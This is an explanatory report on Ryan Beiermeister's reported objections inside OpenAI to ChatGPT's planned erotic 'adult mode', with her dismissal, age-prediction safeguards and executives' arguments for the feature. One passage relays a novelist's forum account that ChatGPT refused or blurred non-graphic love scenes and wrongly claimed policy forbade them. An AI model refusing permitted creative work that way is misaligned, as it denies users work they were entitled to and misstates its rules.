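# Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode inside OpenAI

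## Beiermeister, adult mode and the report that made her objections public

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI while the company was preparing "adult mode", a setting that would have let adults have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT. She told colleagues that she opposed the plan, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, and the Journal reported both the dismissal and her opposition on 10 February. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised. The company put adult mode on indefinite hold in March and has not released it.

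### What adult mode was to be

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in October 2025. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax the restrictions'* recalled that early versions of ChatGPT often refused even mild romantic role-play. Altman said OpenAI could now loosen limits it had adopted out of caution over users' mental health, and gave "erotica for verified adults" as his example of what the change would allow. The Model Spec, which OpenAI published in 2024 to set out how its models should behave, had already hinted at the possibility of sexual content, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

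OpenAI planned to let adults have lewd text conversations with ChatGPT but not generate explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A company spokesperson described this as the difference between smut and pornography. Coverage of adult mode often quotes a similar line, "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography". TechSpot attributes it to Altman and treats it as a limit on the new feature, but Gizmodo says it comes from a comment OpenAI gave the news site Mashable around the release of the 2024 document. If Gizmodo is right, the line predates adult mode and is poor evidence of what the feature would have contained.

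Since the feature never came out, all of these descriptions are statements of intent that outsiders cannot check against a finished product. Some engineering had begun. The project appears in ChatGPT's app code as "Citron Mode", with an age check planned for users 18 and over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

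Other companies were already in this market. Fortune (2025) listed Character.ai and Replika, which sell AI companions, and the "companion mode" that Elon Musk's company xAI had added to its chatbot Grok, with a highly sexualised anime character called Ani. ChatGPT's audience set it apart. People use it at work, at home and for school, and around 100 million teenagers use it every week, according to a Journal figure that Engadget repeats. An erotic setting in ChatGPT would depend on OpenAI's ability to tell those teenagers from adults.

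### Age prediction and age verification

OpenAI had two methods for doing so, and press coverage often confuses them.

Age prediction is software that estimates, from an account's details and behaviour, whether its user is under 18. Before OpenAI introduced it, teenagers received extra protections only if they gave their real age when they signed up. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it was rolling the software out to ChatGPT's consumer plans. If the software estimates that an account probably belongs to a minor, ChatGPT automatically limits exposure to sensitive material. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* described the rollout as part of the preparation for adult content.

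Age verification checks a user's age against evidence. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users verify their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Some users do this because local law requires it, and others because age prediction wrongly classified them as under 18 and they want the full service back.

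That second use addresses only one of the two mistakes that age prediction can make. Adults misclassified as teenagers will notice the restrictions and have a reason to send in a selfie, but teenagers misclassified as adults have no reason to complain. The missed-minor rate is the share of under-18 users misclassified as adults, and it matters most for adult mode. Engadget and The Decoder both attribute an error rate of this kind to OpenAI's "age verification", but the company's reply, as Engadget reports it, was about its prediction algorithm.

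OpenAI announced the general rollout of age prediction about two weeks after it dismissed Beiermeister. Any doubts she voiced at the company about keeping teenagers out of adult mode therefore came before the software was in wide use, though she may well have seen internal test results.

### Her career and her team

Beiermeister studied political science at Northwestern University. In 2012 she won the top individual speaker award at the national college debate championship, according to *Ryan Beiermeister*, a biography published by her current employer, Founders Fund. According to the LinkedIn profile that TechSpot cites, she then spent seven years at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. She rose to vice president and led development of Gotham, an analysis platform used by military, intelligence and civil agencies.

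She next worked as a product director at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker profile for a start-up conference in Helsinki, lists her portfolio there as election integrity, public health and youth safety. Founders Fund's description of the job mentions elections and "social issue teams" but not young people. Neither describes what she built. If the Slush profile is accurate, she had already managed products meant to protect minors, who use Meta's services in huge numbers, before she joined OpenAI.

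She was at OpenAI by early 2025, when she started a mentoring programme for women there. Neither biography gives the month she joined or names the executive she reported to. The missing name matters more, because without it, it is unclear how far up the company her objections would normally have gone. Altman and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, were the people promoting adult mode in public, and both were certainly senior to her.

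OpenAI's product policy team is responsible for developing, implementing, enforcing and communicating the policies that govern use of the company's services, according to the job advertisement *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*. Those policies tell customers what they may not do with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. The version in force in late 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), prohibits, for example, fraud, academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions about housing, credit or employment without human review. The team also works on child safety, and in early 2026 OpenAI advertised for someone to shape its approach to the subject.

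Headlines called Beiermeister a "safety" executive, and Founders Fund describes her as having led "AI safety work". Her field was how people use OpenAI's products and how the company stops them when they break its rules, rather than the risk of advanced AI systems escaping human control, which "AI safety" can also mean. The plan to permit erotica while keeping it from minors fell within that field, and her team would presumably have had to write the rules for adult mode and see to their enforcement. Her doubts that the safeguards would hold therefore concerned work close to her own. Neither her title nor the team's job description establishes whether she had the power to delay or block a launch.

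She is now a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, where she invests in early-stage companies in AI infrastructure, defence, energy and biotechnology.

### The Journal's report of 10 February 2026

Nearly everything publicly known about Beiermeister's objections comes from one Wall Street Journal article. The article is paywalled, and most people learned of it through outlets that summarised and quoted it. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), published the next day, is one of the more careful summaries and separates the claims of the Journal's sources from the two on-the-record statements. Frank Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, published by Futurism, reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence and quotes the Journal's description of the mentoring programme.

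| Claim in the Journal's report | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026 | Unnamed people; OpenAI's statement confirms a "departure" |
| The company's stated ground was sex discrimination against a male colleague | Unnamed people; her statement confirms that there was such an allegation |
| The allegation is false | Beiermeister, on the record |
| Her departure had no connection with any issue she raised | OpenAI, on the record |
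| She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode | Unnamed people |
| She doubted OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content and its ability to keep adult material from teenagers | Unnamed people |
| She started a mentoring programme for women in early 2025 | Unnamed people "familiar with the matter" |

Beiermeister's only statement in the article is about her dismissal and does not mention adult mode: "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." The outlets that summarised the article quote no memo, email or remark of hers about the feature, so every available version of her argument is a paraphrase of what other people remembered or chose to pass on.

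OpenAI's statement is nearly as short. It credited Beiermeister with "valuable contributions" and said that she had not left over "any issue she raised" during her time there. In the parts that the press quoted, the company neither confirmed nor denied that she had objected to adult mode, and it did not mention discrimination. Several outlets nonetheless attribute the discrimination charge to OpenAI's public position. Landymore writes that the company "maintains" it, and TechRadar writes that the company tied her exit to it. Newser attributes the charge to the Journal's sources, and Gizmodo to what the company told Beiermeister when it dismissed her. Newser's and Gizmodo's attributions are safer, given the quoted evidence.

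Beiermeister's opposition to the feature is fairly well established, because the Journal had more than one unnamed source and neither OpenAI nor Beiermeister disputed it in their statements, although both had the chance. The details are less certain. The summaries don't specify how many people the Journal spoke to, how close they were to the discussions or whether they had a stake in the outcome. They also don't date her objections. TechRadar reports that she was dismissed "soon after" she raised her concerns, but Landymore and Gizmodo place the objections only at some point before the dismissal. The other outlets' coverage adds no support, since all of them were repeating the Journal.

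The article also reported that some other staff had objected to the plan, as had members of a council on "well-being and AI". Gizmodo describes this council as "inside OpenAI", which is misleading because the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI consists of eight outside advisers, whom OpenAI announced on 14 October 2025.

The council's unanimous warning to the company and the figure for how often minors were missed come from further reporting on adult mode that the Journal published in March. Later coverage often combines these details with Beiermeister's story, but in Engadget's account of that reporting, neither comes from her. Both are relevant to whether her reported worries were justified, though they don't show what she knew or argued.

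### Chronology

- **October 2025:** Altman announces that ChatGPT will allow erotica for verified adults, and on 15 October posts a clarification after the reaction to that point.
- **December 2025:** Simo says that she expects adult mode to arrive in the first quarter of 2026.
- **Early January 2026:** OpenAI dismisses Beiermeister.
- **20 January 2026:** OpenAI announces the rollout of age prediction on ChatGPT.
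- **10 February 2026:** The Wall Street Journal reports her dismissal and her opposition to adult mode.
- **Start of March 2026:** OpenAI postpones adult mode, citing work of higher priority.
- **Late March 2026:** The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has put adult mode on hold indefinitely.

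## What Beiermeister reportedly argued

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Beiermeister opposed adult mode and feared that it would harm users. She also reportedly thought that OpenAI's mechanisms against child-exploitation content were not effective enough and that the company could not do enough to keep adult content from teenagers. The two claims about safeguards are specific enough to reconstruct as arguments. The fear of harm is much vaguer, but whether she wanted OpenAI to delay adult mode or abandon it depends largely on what harm she feared.

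### Her opposition and the fear of harm

The outlets that summarised the Journal agree that she was against the plan, but they word it differently. Landymore writes that she told colleagues she "was opposed to" OpenAI's plans to launch the feature, and Gizmodo writes that she "had stated her opposition". The American Bazaar says only that she "expressed criticism" of it. Criticism is weaker than opposition, since a manager can criticise a feature and still want it released. "Opposed" is better supported, but it leaves open whether she objected to the whole idea or to launching it on the planned schedule with the safeguards OpenAI then had.

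These summaries word Beiermeister's fear of harm differently, and several leave it out. Landymore, Gizmodo, Newser and TechRadar attribute no general worry about users' wellbeing to her. Artificial Intelligence Newswire's *OpenAI Executive Who Opposed ‘Adult Mode’ Fired for Sexual Discrimination Allegations* lists "potential user harm" among her objections, while Townhall's *OpenAI Fires Executive Who Warned About Adult Mode* (2026) describes a narrower alarm about "vulnerable users — especially children".

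Both outlets also link Beiermeister to a warning about emotional attachment that the Journal attributed to researchers at OpenAI rather than to her. Artificial Intelligence Newswire gives "unhealthy emotional attachments to AI personas" as an example of the harm she feared. Townhall writes that "Beiermeister and others" worried about several problems, including users' emotional dependence on AI companions, but doesn't specify who raised which concern.

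Landymore reports Beiermeister's two doubts about safeguards, then discusses unhealthy attachment to chatbots as background in the next paragraph. Landymore never attributes the attachment concern to her, but a hurried reader could mistakenly do so. Townhall is also imprecise elsewhere, quoting her denial of the discrimination charge as "entirely untrue" where the other outlets have "absolutely false".

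The misattribution changes the nature of her criticism. Her reported doubts about age checks and filters were a judgement about enforcement, which was her job. The prediction that erotic chats will deepen an adult's attachment to a chatbot is a psychological claim, and it would count against adult mode even if every user were a verified adult. She may have believed it, but as far as the summaries show, the Journal's sources did not say so.

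The request that OpenAI reconsider the launch wasn't hers either: Gizmodo attributes it to the Expert Council.

### Two separate doubts about safeguards

The summaries are closer to one another on the safeguards, though they differ in strength.

| Summary | Child-exploitation content | Teenagers and adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Newser | She had concerns about OpenAI's ability to block it reliably | She had concerns about OpenAI's ability to keep minors away |
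| TechRadar | The blocking mechanisms were not strong enough | Keeping teenagers out would be far harder than executives seemed to believe |
| Landymore | The guardrails were not strong enough | An instance of the same weakness |
| Artificial Intelligence Newswire | She questioned whether OpenAI could reliably prevent exposure to it | The safeguards were insufficient |

TechRadar's version of the claim about teenagers is the strongest, because it says that keeping adult content from them would be harder than executives believed. That would mean Beiermeister knew how difficult executives thought it would be and believed they were underestimating it. None of the other summaries includes this comparison, and the journalist may have added it. It is safer to attribute to her only the simpler claim that OpenAI could not keep adult content from teenagers well enough.

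Landymore's version instead errs by treating teenagers' access to adult content as part of the failure to stop child-exploitation content. These are separate failures. The first depends on who is using ChatGPT, as when a 15-year-old reads an erotic story about two adults that OpenAI would have allowed an adult to read. The second depends on what ChatGPT writes, since OpenAI doesn't allow users of any age to have sexual content about a child. Age checks address the first and content filters the second, so even a perfect version of one remedy would leave the other failure in place.

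### The argument from teenagers' access

The sources reported her conclusions about the safeguards but not the reasoning that led from them to opposing the launch. A reconstruction of the argument about teenagers needs four premises:

1. Many teenagers use ChatGPT.
2. Adult mode would add erotic conversation to the product they already use, so OpenAI's age controls would have to keep them out of it.
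3. OpenAI could not, at the time, keep adult content from teenagers sufficiently well.
4. OpenAI should not release such content until it can.

Only the third premise is reportedly Beiermeister's. The first two are hard to dispute, given that roughly 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week and given OpenAI's plan to offer adult mode inside ChatGPT. The disagreement is over the word "sufficiently" in the third premise and over all of the fourth.

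No age control stops everybody. TechRadar points out that teenagers often get past restrictions on social platforms and that people can fool identity checks. If Beiermeister meant that OpenAI had to stop every teenager, no company could meet her standard, and her argument would rule out adult mode permanently. If she meant that too many would get through, her argument depends on how many would. With 100 million teenagers, each percentage point in the share of minors missed means the software would treat up to a million more of them as adults. Whether a given rate is tolerable depends on how harmful the content is and what other barriers exist. The summaries don't include a threshold from her, so it isn't possible to say what result would have satisfied her.

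A defender of adult mode could also reject the fourth premise. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI would probably argue that erotic chatbots exist whether or not it offers one. On that view, the only relevant harm is the extra exposure ChatGPT would cause, and a determined teenager can already find such material elsewhere. The argument is weaker for teenagers who aren't looking for erotic material, because they already use ChatGPT for homework and an erotic setting there would be easier to reach than a specialist companion app.

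### The argument from child-exploitation content

This argument needs a linking premise that the summaries leave out:

1. OpenAI must prevent ChatGPT from producing sexual content involving children, whoever asks for it.
2. OpenAI's mechanisms for doing so were not effective enough at the time.
3. Allowing erotica for adults would make failures more common, more serious or harder to catch.
4. OpenAI should not take on that added risk until the mechanisms improve.

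The sources attribute only the second premise to her. By itself, it is a criticism of ChatGPT as it already was, and the obvious response would be to fix the filters whether or not adult mode went ahead. It becomes an objection to adult mode only when combined with the third premise.

That premise is plausible. A chatbot that refuses nearly all sexual requests also refuses most of the forbidden ones, without having to tell them apart. Once it writes erotica for adults, it has to distinguish permitted sexual content from forbidden content, even in fiction where a character's age is vague or changes partway through a conversation. Errors that a blanket refusal used to hide could then let forbidden content through. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well the filters work, and Beiermeister's reported remarks don't settle that.

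TechRadar itself argues that once an explicit capability exists, people can repurpose it in ways its designers did not foresee. It cites xAI's Grok, which users reportedly used to make sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent, prompting investigations by British regulators. The example shows a company discovering too late that its restrictions were inadequate. It is only loosely comparable to adult mode, though, because the Grok case involved altered images of real people and OpenAI planned to allow only text. There is also no sign that Beiermeister made the comparison.

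Her role at OpenAI lends the claim about filters some weight. Slush describes her as having led the "enforcement systems" for responsible use of OpenAI's products as well as the policies. If that is accurate, she was criticising systems that were at least partly her own responsibility, and she would have known more about their failures than most of her colleagues. She could still have been wrong. People who run enforcement see the failures every day and may apply a stricter standard than others in the company would, and reasonable colleagues could have looked at the same failures and judged them manageable.

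### What the arguments do not assume

Both arguments depend on what OpenAI was able to do when she spoke, perhaps in late 2025, and neither requires erotica to be wrong in itself. Someone who thinks adults should be free to read and write any erotic text could still accept every premise and oppose the launch.

Much of the public argument was about erotica itself rather than safeguards. TechRadar asks why a steamy story from a chatbot deserves different treatment from a romance novel. That is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to erotica as such, but it doesn't address Beiermeister's reported doubts about safeguards. She could accept the novel and still ask whether minors would get access, or what else the chatbot would write on request. An effective reply would have to show that the age controls and filters worked, or that their failures would do little harm.

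Her claims about safeguards also applied only to the safeguards in place at the time. OpenAI rolled out age prediction across its consumer plans after it dismissed her, and both the software and the filters could have improved later. Their performance in the summer of 2026 would therefore not prove whether she had been right in December 2025.

### Would better safeguards have changed her mind?

If Beiermeister objected only because OpenAI could not yet keep teenagers out or block child-exploitation content, the company could probably have resolved her objection by learning to do both. She would then have been arguing for a delay, perhaps a long one.

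The reported fear of harm complicates this, because its implications depend on who she thought would be harmed. If she was thinking mainly of minors, as Townhall's wording suggests, the fear adds little to the claim about teenagers beyond explaining why weak age controls would matter. If she was thinking of adults as well, neither age controls nor filters would have been enough, because the people at risk would include the adults the feature was meant for. Other measures might have helped, such as limits on long sessions or romantic role-play, but they would have changed the feature itself. On the strongest version of this reading, she thought adult mode was a bad idea for anyone.

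The evidence fits either reading. The word "users" ordinarily includes adults, and the sources reported the fear alongside her opposition to the feature rather than as a consequence of weak age controls. Both points slightly favour the broader reading. But the only specific failings she reportedly identified concern children and teenagers, and the one detailed account of harm to adults came from the researchers. It is safe to say only that she opposed adult mode as OpenAI planned it and with the protections it had. Whether she would have accepted a later, better-protected version is unknown. The evidence doesn't establish that she opposed erotica on principle or that she merely wanted more time.

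### What remains unknown

No memo by Beiermeister has surfaced, so outsiders can't tell how fully she developed her argument. The Journal's sources could have given much the same summary of a long written case or a few remarks in conversation.

It is also unclear whom she told. The sources said that she told "colleagues", which could mean people on her own team, executives above her or friends at work. That doesn't establish that she formally tried to stop the launch, although TechRadar and Townhall suggest it with terms such as "warned" and "raised alarms". OpenAI's reference to "any issue she raised" doesn't identify an audience either.

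No outlet gives a date for her objections, either. If she was responding to Altman's public announcement, she must have objected between October 2025 and her dismissal in early January, and the leave of absence that Landymore mentions may narrow the period further. But OpenAI must have discussed adult mode internally before Altman announced it, and she could have objected then. Townhall says only that the dismissal came "right after" she raised her concerns. Readers who infer retaliation from the timing are relying on an interval that no outlet has established.

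The summaries also don't report what evidence she had. She could have drawn on internal tests of age prediction, records of how often users got past ChatGPT's filters, or her earlier work on youth safety at Meta. A measured failure rate would be strong support, while a general impression from another company's products would be closer to an educated guess.

No account says whether anyone at OpenAI rebutted Beiermeister's objections in detail, promised improvements or ignored her. Artificial Intelligence Newswire writes that Altman defended adult mode "despite these concerns", which suggests he was answering her, but the defence it quotes, about treating "adult users like adults", comes from his public case for the feature.

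Beiermeister could fill most of these gaps, but she does not appear to have spoken publicly about adult mode since the Journal's report. Her biographies at Founders Fund and Slush mention her work at OpenAI but not the feature. Slush listed her as a speaker at its Helsinki conference, scheduled for 18 and 19 November 2026, but it is not clear whether she spoke. Her silence could mean that she accepts the Journal's account, that legal advice keeps her from discussing her time at OpenAI, or that she has moved on to other work.

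## The case for adult mode and who pushed it forward

Adults can buy erotic novels and watch explicit films, and supporters of adult mode saw no good reason for ChatGPT to have stricter rules for them than a bookshop does. Sam Altman made that case publicly in October 2025. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran ChatGPT, gave a launch date, and two months later she defended the idea in an interview. OpenAI had been raising the possibility of sexual content since May 2024, a year before it hired Simo.

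### The argument from adult freedom

The case for adult mode is that if an adult asks for writing that is legal and harms nobody else, OpenAI needs a better reason to refuse than other people's distaste. Altman drew a comparison with R-rated films, which cinemas show freely to adults but not to children.

Blanket refusals also hinder some people who aren't looking for erotica, such as novelists writing love scenes. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a novelist described role-playing scenes with ChatGPT to work out the adult side of a book. The novelist said that the scenes relied on metaphor, were never graphic, and had mostly been written by ChatGPT. Within two weeks, according to the post, ChatGPT was either refusing to write them, saying that OpenAI's policy forbade them, or writing them so vaguely that the novelist couldn't follow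 the action. This is one user's account, but it fits TechRadar's recollection that early versions of ChatGPT often refused even mild romance.

OpenAI could have addressed the novelist's complaint by making ChatGPT better at love scenes in fiction, without offering erotic conversation to any adult who asked. So supporters of adult mode also have to argue that adults should be allowed erotica for its own sake, and the comparison with films is meant to support that claim.

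Supporters can answer critics who worry about teenagers by arguing that an age gate would let OpenAI be both looser with adults and stricter with minors. A chatbot that can't tell a 15-year-old from a 45-year-old has to apply the same rules to both, and those rules will probably be too strict for the adult or too lax for the teenager. OpenAI tightened its rules for minors on 18 December 2025 by adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, according to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The company also told Nolan, for *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025), that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age.

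However, the stricter rules for teenagers didn't depend on adult mode, since OpenAI adopted them and never released the erotic setting. And looser rules for adults are safe for teenagers only if the age gate works, which Beiermeister reportedly doubted.

### From "NSFW content" to text-only erotica

OpenAI first raised the possibility in the original Model Spec of May 2024, writing that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". It used NSFW ("not safe for work") to cover profanity and extreme gore as well as erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that the company wanted to start a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images. In the interview, carried by Michigan Public (2024), she said that people should have "maximum control" as long as they broke no law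 and violated nobody's rights. She ruled out deepfakes and denied that OpenAI was then trying to make AI porn, but added that the answer "depends on your definition of porn".

The passage produced headlines about OpenAI and pornography, and a company spokesperson responded with the often-quoted denial of any intention to create AI-generated pornography. The American magazine Reason quotes the denial in an article about those 2024 headlines. This settles the disagreement between Gizmodo and TechSpot in Gizmodo's favour, because it shows that the denial came more than a year before Altman's announcement.

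OpenAI went further in February 2025, when it revised the Model Spec. In a passage that a user quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". It said it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore, both in ChatGPT and through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. It promised a "hard line" against uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Nolan reports that the revised guidelines already permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, which is a stronger claim than "exploring". The two accounts may reflect different parts of a long document. Either way, OpenAI had put the idea in writing well before October 2025.

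By March 2026 OpenAI had settled on a text-only plan, which was narrower than the possibilities Jang had raised. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's reporting from that month, describes the exclusion of images, voice and video as a limit "at launch", so OpenAI may have been leaving itself room to add them later. The company was also trying to keep non-consensual scenarios out of the permitted erotica.

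The spokesperson seems to have described the feature as smut rather than pornography because it produces text without images. The coverage doesn't define either word or describe how explicit the text could become, and a written scene can be as graphic as a filmed one. Leaving out images removes the danger of fake sexual pictures of real people, but it doesn't keep teenagers from reading the text. A chatbot also differs from the romance novel to which defenders compare it, because it answers the reader and can continue for as long as the reader likes.

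### How much demand there was

The petition that campaigners linked most directly to Altman's announcement was *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, which Viktor Draganov, from Stara Zagora in Bulgaria, launched on 27 September 2025. It gathered 3,850 signatures. Draganov objected to OpenAI's "safety routing", which moved conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to a more restricted model without asking the user. The petition asked OpenAI to let users opt out through an "Adult Mode" and to tell them when it rerouted their conversations. It mentioned storytelling, role-play and "emotional processing", but did not mention sex or ask for erotica.

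When Altman announced looser rules on 14 October, Draganov claimed "victory in progress". More than 3,000 people had signed by then, according to *Petition Update #2* (Draganov, 2025). No evidence has emerged that the petition influenced OpenAI, and its signatories were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. It is better evidence that some adults resented safeguards OpenAI had applied to them without asking. One of the petition's complaints, that emotionally vulnerable users would get "sterile, shallow replies when they need authentic connection", also complicates OpenAI's case, because an opt-out would be riskiest for those users.

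Much of the other evidence of demand has a similar problem because it measures companionship rather than erotica. Nolan cites an April 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users, in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, cites a September survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services. Nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, though "intimate or romantic" could cover a great deal. Figures from the investment firm Ark Invest, which Nolan also cites, are more relevant. Ark found that adult-focused AI platforms had captured 14.5% of the market that OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

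404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* describes users role-playing erotic scenes with the general chatbots Claude, Gemini and Grok, whether or not the companies' terms allowed it. This helps the supporters' case more than the surveys do. If adults will do this anyway, a setting with an age check and rules written for the purpose might be safer than filters that users try to get around. It would be safer only if the official version didn't attract many people who would never have used the unofficial one.

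Specialist companion apps and xAI's Grok already offered what OpenAI was proposing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably "seen a strong demand signal from users". Ji thought the company might be trying to keep its existing audience while winning some customers from services such as Replika. But competition didn't force OpenAI to follow. Microsoft, its longtime close partner, declined to build erotic chatbots, and Fortune (2025) quotes the explanation "Other companies will build that."

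### Altman's posts of October 2025

Altman announced the change on X on 14 October. He justified the looser limits by saying OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. He said a new version of ChatGPT would let people choose a more human personality, and would act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quotes both that passage and the plan that drew attention, which was to allow content such as erotica for "verified adults" as OpenAI extended its age-gating, under its principle to "treat adult users like adults". In a separate post, Altman added that users would get erotica only if they asked for it.

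Draganov's petition, written more than two weeks earlier, had already called on OpenAI to keep an existing promise to treat adults like adults. Altman added a specific commitment to erotica.

Criticism followed immediately. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American anti-pornography group, argued that nobody, including adults, should have erotic role-play with chatbots. Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, wrote, "I don't see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough." He added that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT and that the effects on young adults were unknown.

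Altman replied on 15 October that the announcement had "blown up on the erotica point" far more than he expected, and that erotica was only one example of more freedom for adults. He said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to draw boundaries as society does with R-rated films. But the new freedoms would not "apply across the board", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from others, and for teenagers it would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

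Altman's "moral police" line, his best-known defence of adult mode, is a good answer to the anti-pornography group, which objected to erotica itself. But Cuban doubted that OpenAI could protect teenagers in practice, and saying that their safety comes first doesn't resolve that doubt. Beiermeister reportedly had the same kind of doubt, so the line doesn't address her concern about teenagers either.

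Altman had not warned his staff before he posted, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's March 2026 report. The post frustrated people inside the company, partly because OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council only hours earlier. Employees were more likely surprised by the public commitment and its timing than by the idea, which had been in the Model Spec for 17 months. OpenAI told Nolan that the announcement was part of a plan to build on that document. The Decoder's summary doesn't identify which employees had no notice, but if the product policy team was among them, Beiermeister would have had to prepare rules for a promise that her chief executive had already made.

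### Growth and revenue

Altman had discussed sexual features two months before the announcement, in an August 2025 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He said OpenAI could do many things that would "juice growth or revenue" in the short term but conflict with its users' long-term interests, and that he was proud of how rarely the company did them. When Abram asked for an example, he paused for about five seconds, by 404 Media's count, and answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said that one would probably increase the time people spent on ChatGPT, and Altman agreed that apparently it did.

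404 Media and The Information both read the October announcement in the light of that interview, and critics took it as a reversal. Altman could be defended on the grounds that an avatar such as Grok's Ani can draw users back, while he was now proposing text that people would get only on request. This is only a partial defence, because erotic conversation can also hold a user's attention for hours. The interview shows at least that Altman saw sexual features as a way to grow and as a temptation for the company.

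The Journal later reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's summary is consistent with the interview, but it is weaker evidence because it gives no quotation, date or audience. An outside expert on dating chatbots also told O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, that ChatGPT subscriptions weren't earning much and that erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money".

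OpenAI needed money. Deutsche Bank projected that the company would lose $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the number incorrect. Someone familiar with OpenAI's projections said they were in line with reports that it would burn through $111 billion by 2030.

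The commercial motive doesn't weaken the argument from adult freedom. It matters more for safeguards, because a company that expects a feature to bring in subscribers has a reason to decide a little too early that its age checks are good enough. That makes the views of people whose job is enforcement more valuable. There is no direct evidence that revenue affected how anyone at OpenAI received Beiermeister's objections.

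### Simo's launch date and her defence of the feature

OpenAI hired Simo in May 2025, after she had worked at Facebook for about ten years and at the grocery-delivery company Instacart. In November she told Wired that Meta had failed at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society" and contrasted Meta with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). She wasn't talking about adult mode, but it is fair to judge her later statements by that standard.

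At a press briefing about a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December 2025, she said that she expected adult mode to launch in the first quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first. The Verge's *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* reports that the company was testing its software in some countries to see whether it could identify teenagers "and not mis-identify adults".

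Simo, the executive responsible for ChatGPT, publicly acknowledged a few weeks before OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister that age prediction was not yet ready for adult mode. She and Beiermeister may have held similar views on that point. Their disagreement, if they had one, could have been over whether the software would be good enough by the end of March, or over how good it needed to be. Simo named no error rate that would have delayed the launch. As The Verge reports it, her condition covered only age prediction, not the filters against child-exploitation content that Beiermeister reportedly also doubted.

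Simo gave her fullest defence in an interview for the podcast *Access*. According to MediaPost's *Simo*, she thought it was acceptable for adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT or read "spicy literature", and that it was not OpenAI's place to refuse them. Users would get such content only if they asked for it, not while they were booking a trip. She expected emotional relationships with chatbots to become an "accepted thing", because people are "built to develop attachment to intelligent things". OpenAI aimed to prevent "the bad kind of attachments" and was studying the question with psychologists.

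Simo recorded the interview on Friday, 6 February 2026, according to podcast co-host Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. Beiermeister had left about a month earlier, and the dispute was not yet public. The interview appeared on 11 February, the day after the Journal reported Beiermeister's dismissal, so it was not a response to that report. Simo's reasoning was close to Altman's, but she spent more time on attachment, which his October posts had touched on mainly through promises about users in crisis.

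### Who decided

Altman announced adult mode, and Simo managed the product that would have contained it. The public evidence doesn't establish whether Altman, Simo, or both made the decision.

Heath said in February 2026 that Altman ran research and computing, and that everything else, including ChatGPT, reported to Simo. If "everything else" included product policy, Beiermeister worked in Simo's part of the company, though Heath's list of products and businesses doesn't mention that team. In the Business Insider profile that Daring Fireball quotes, Simo said she had been promised the autonomy to run her side of OpenAI. She said Altman deferred to her when he didn't feel strongly about something, and that when he did, they would "debate it out".

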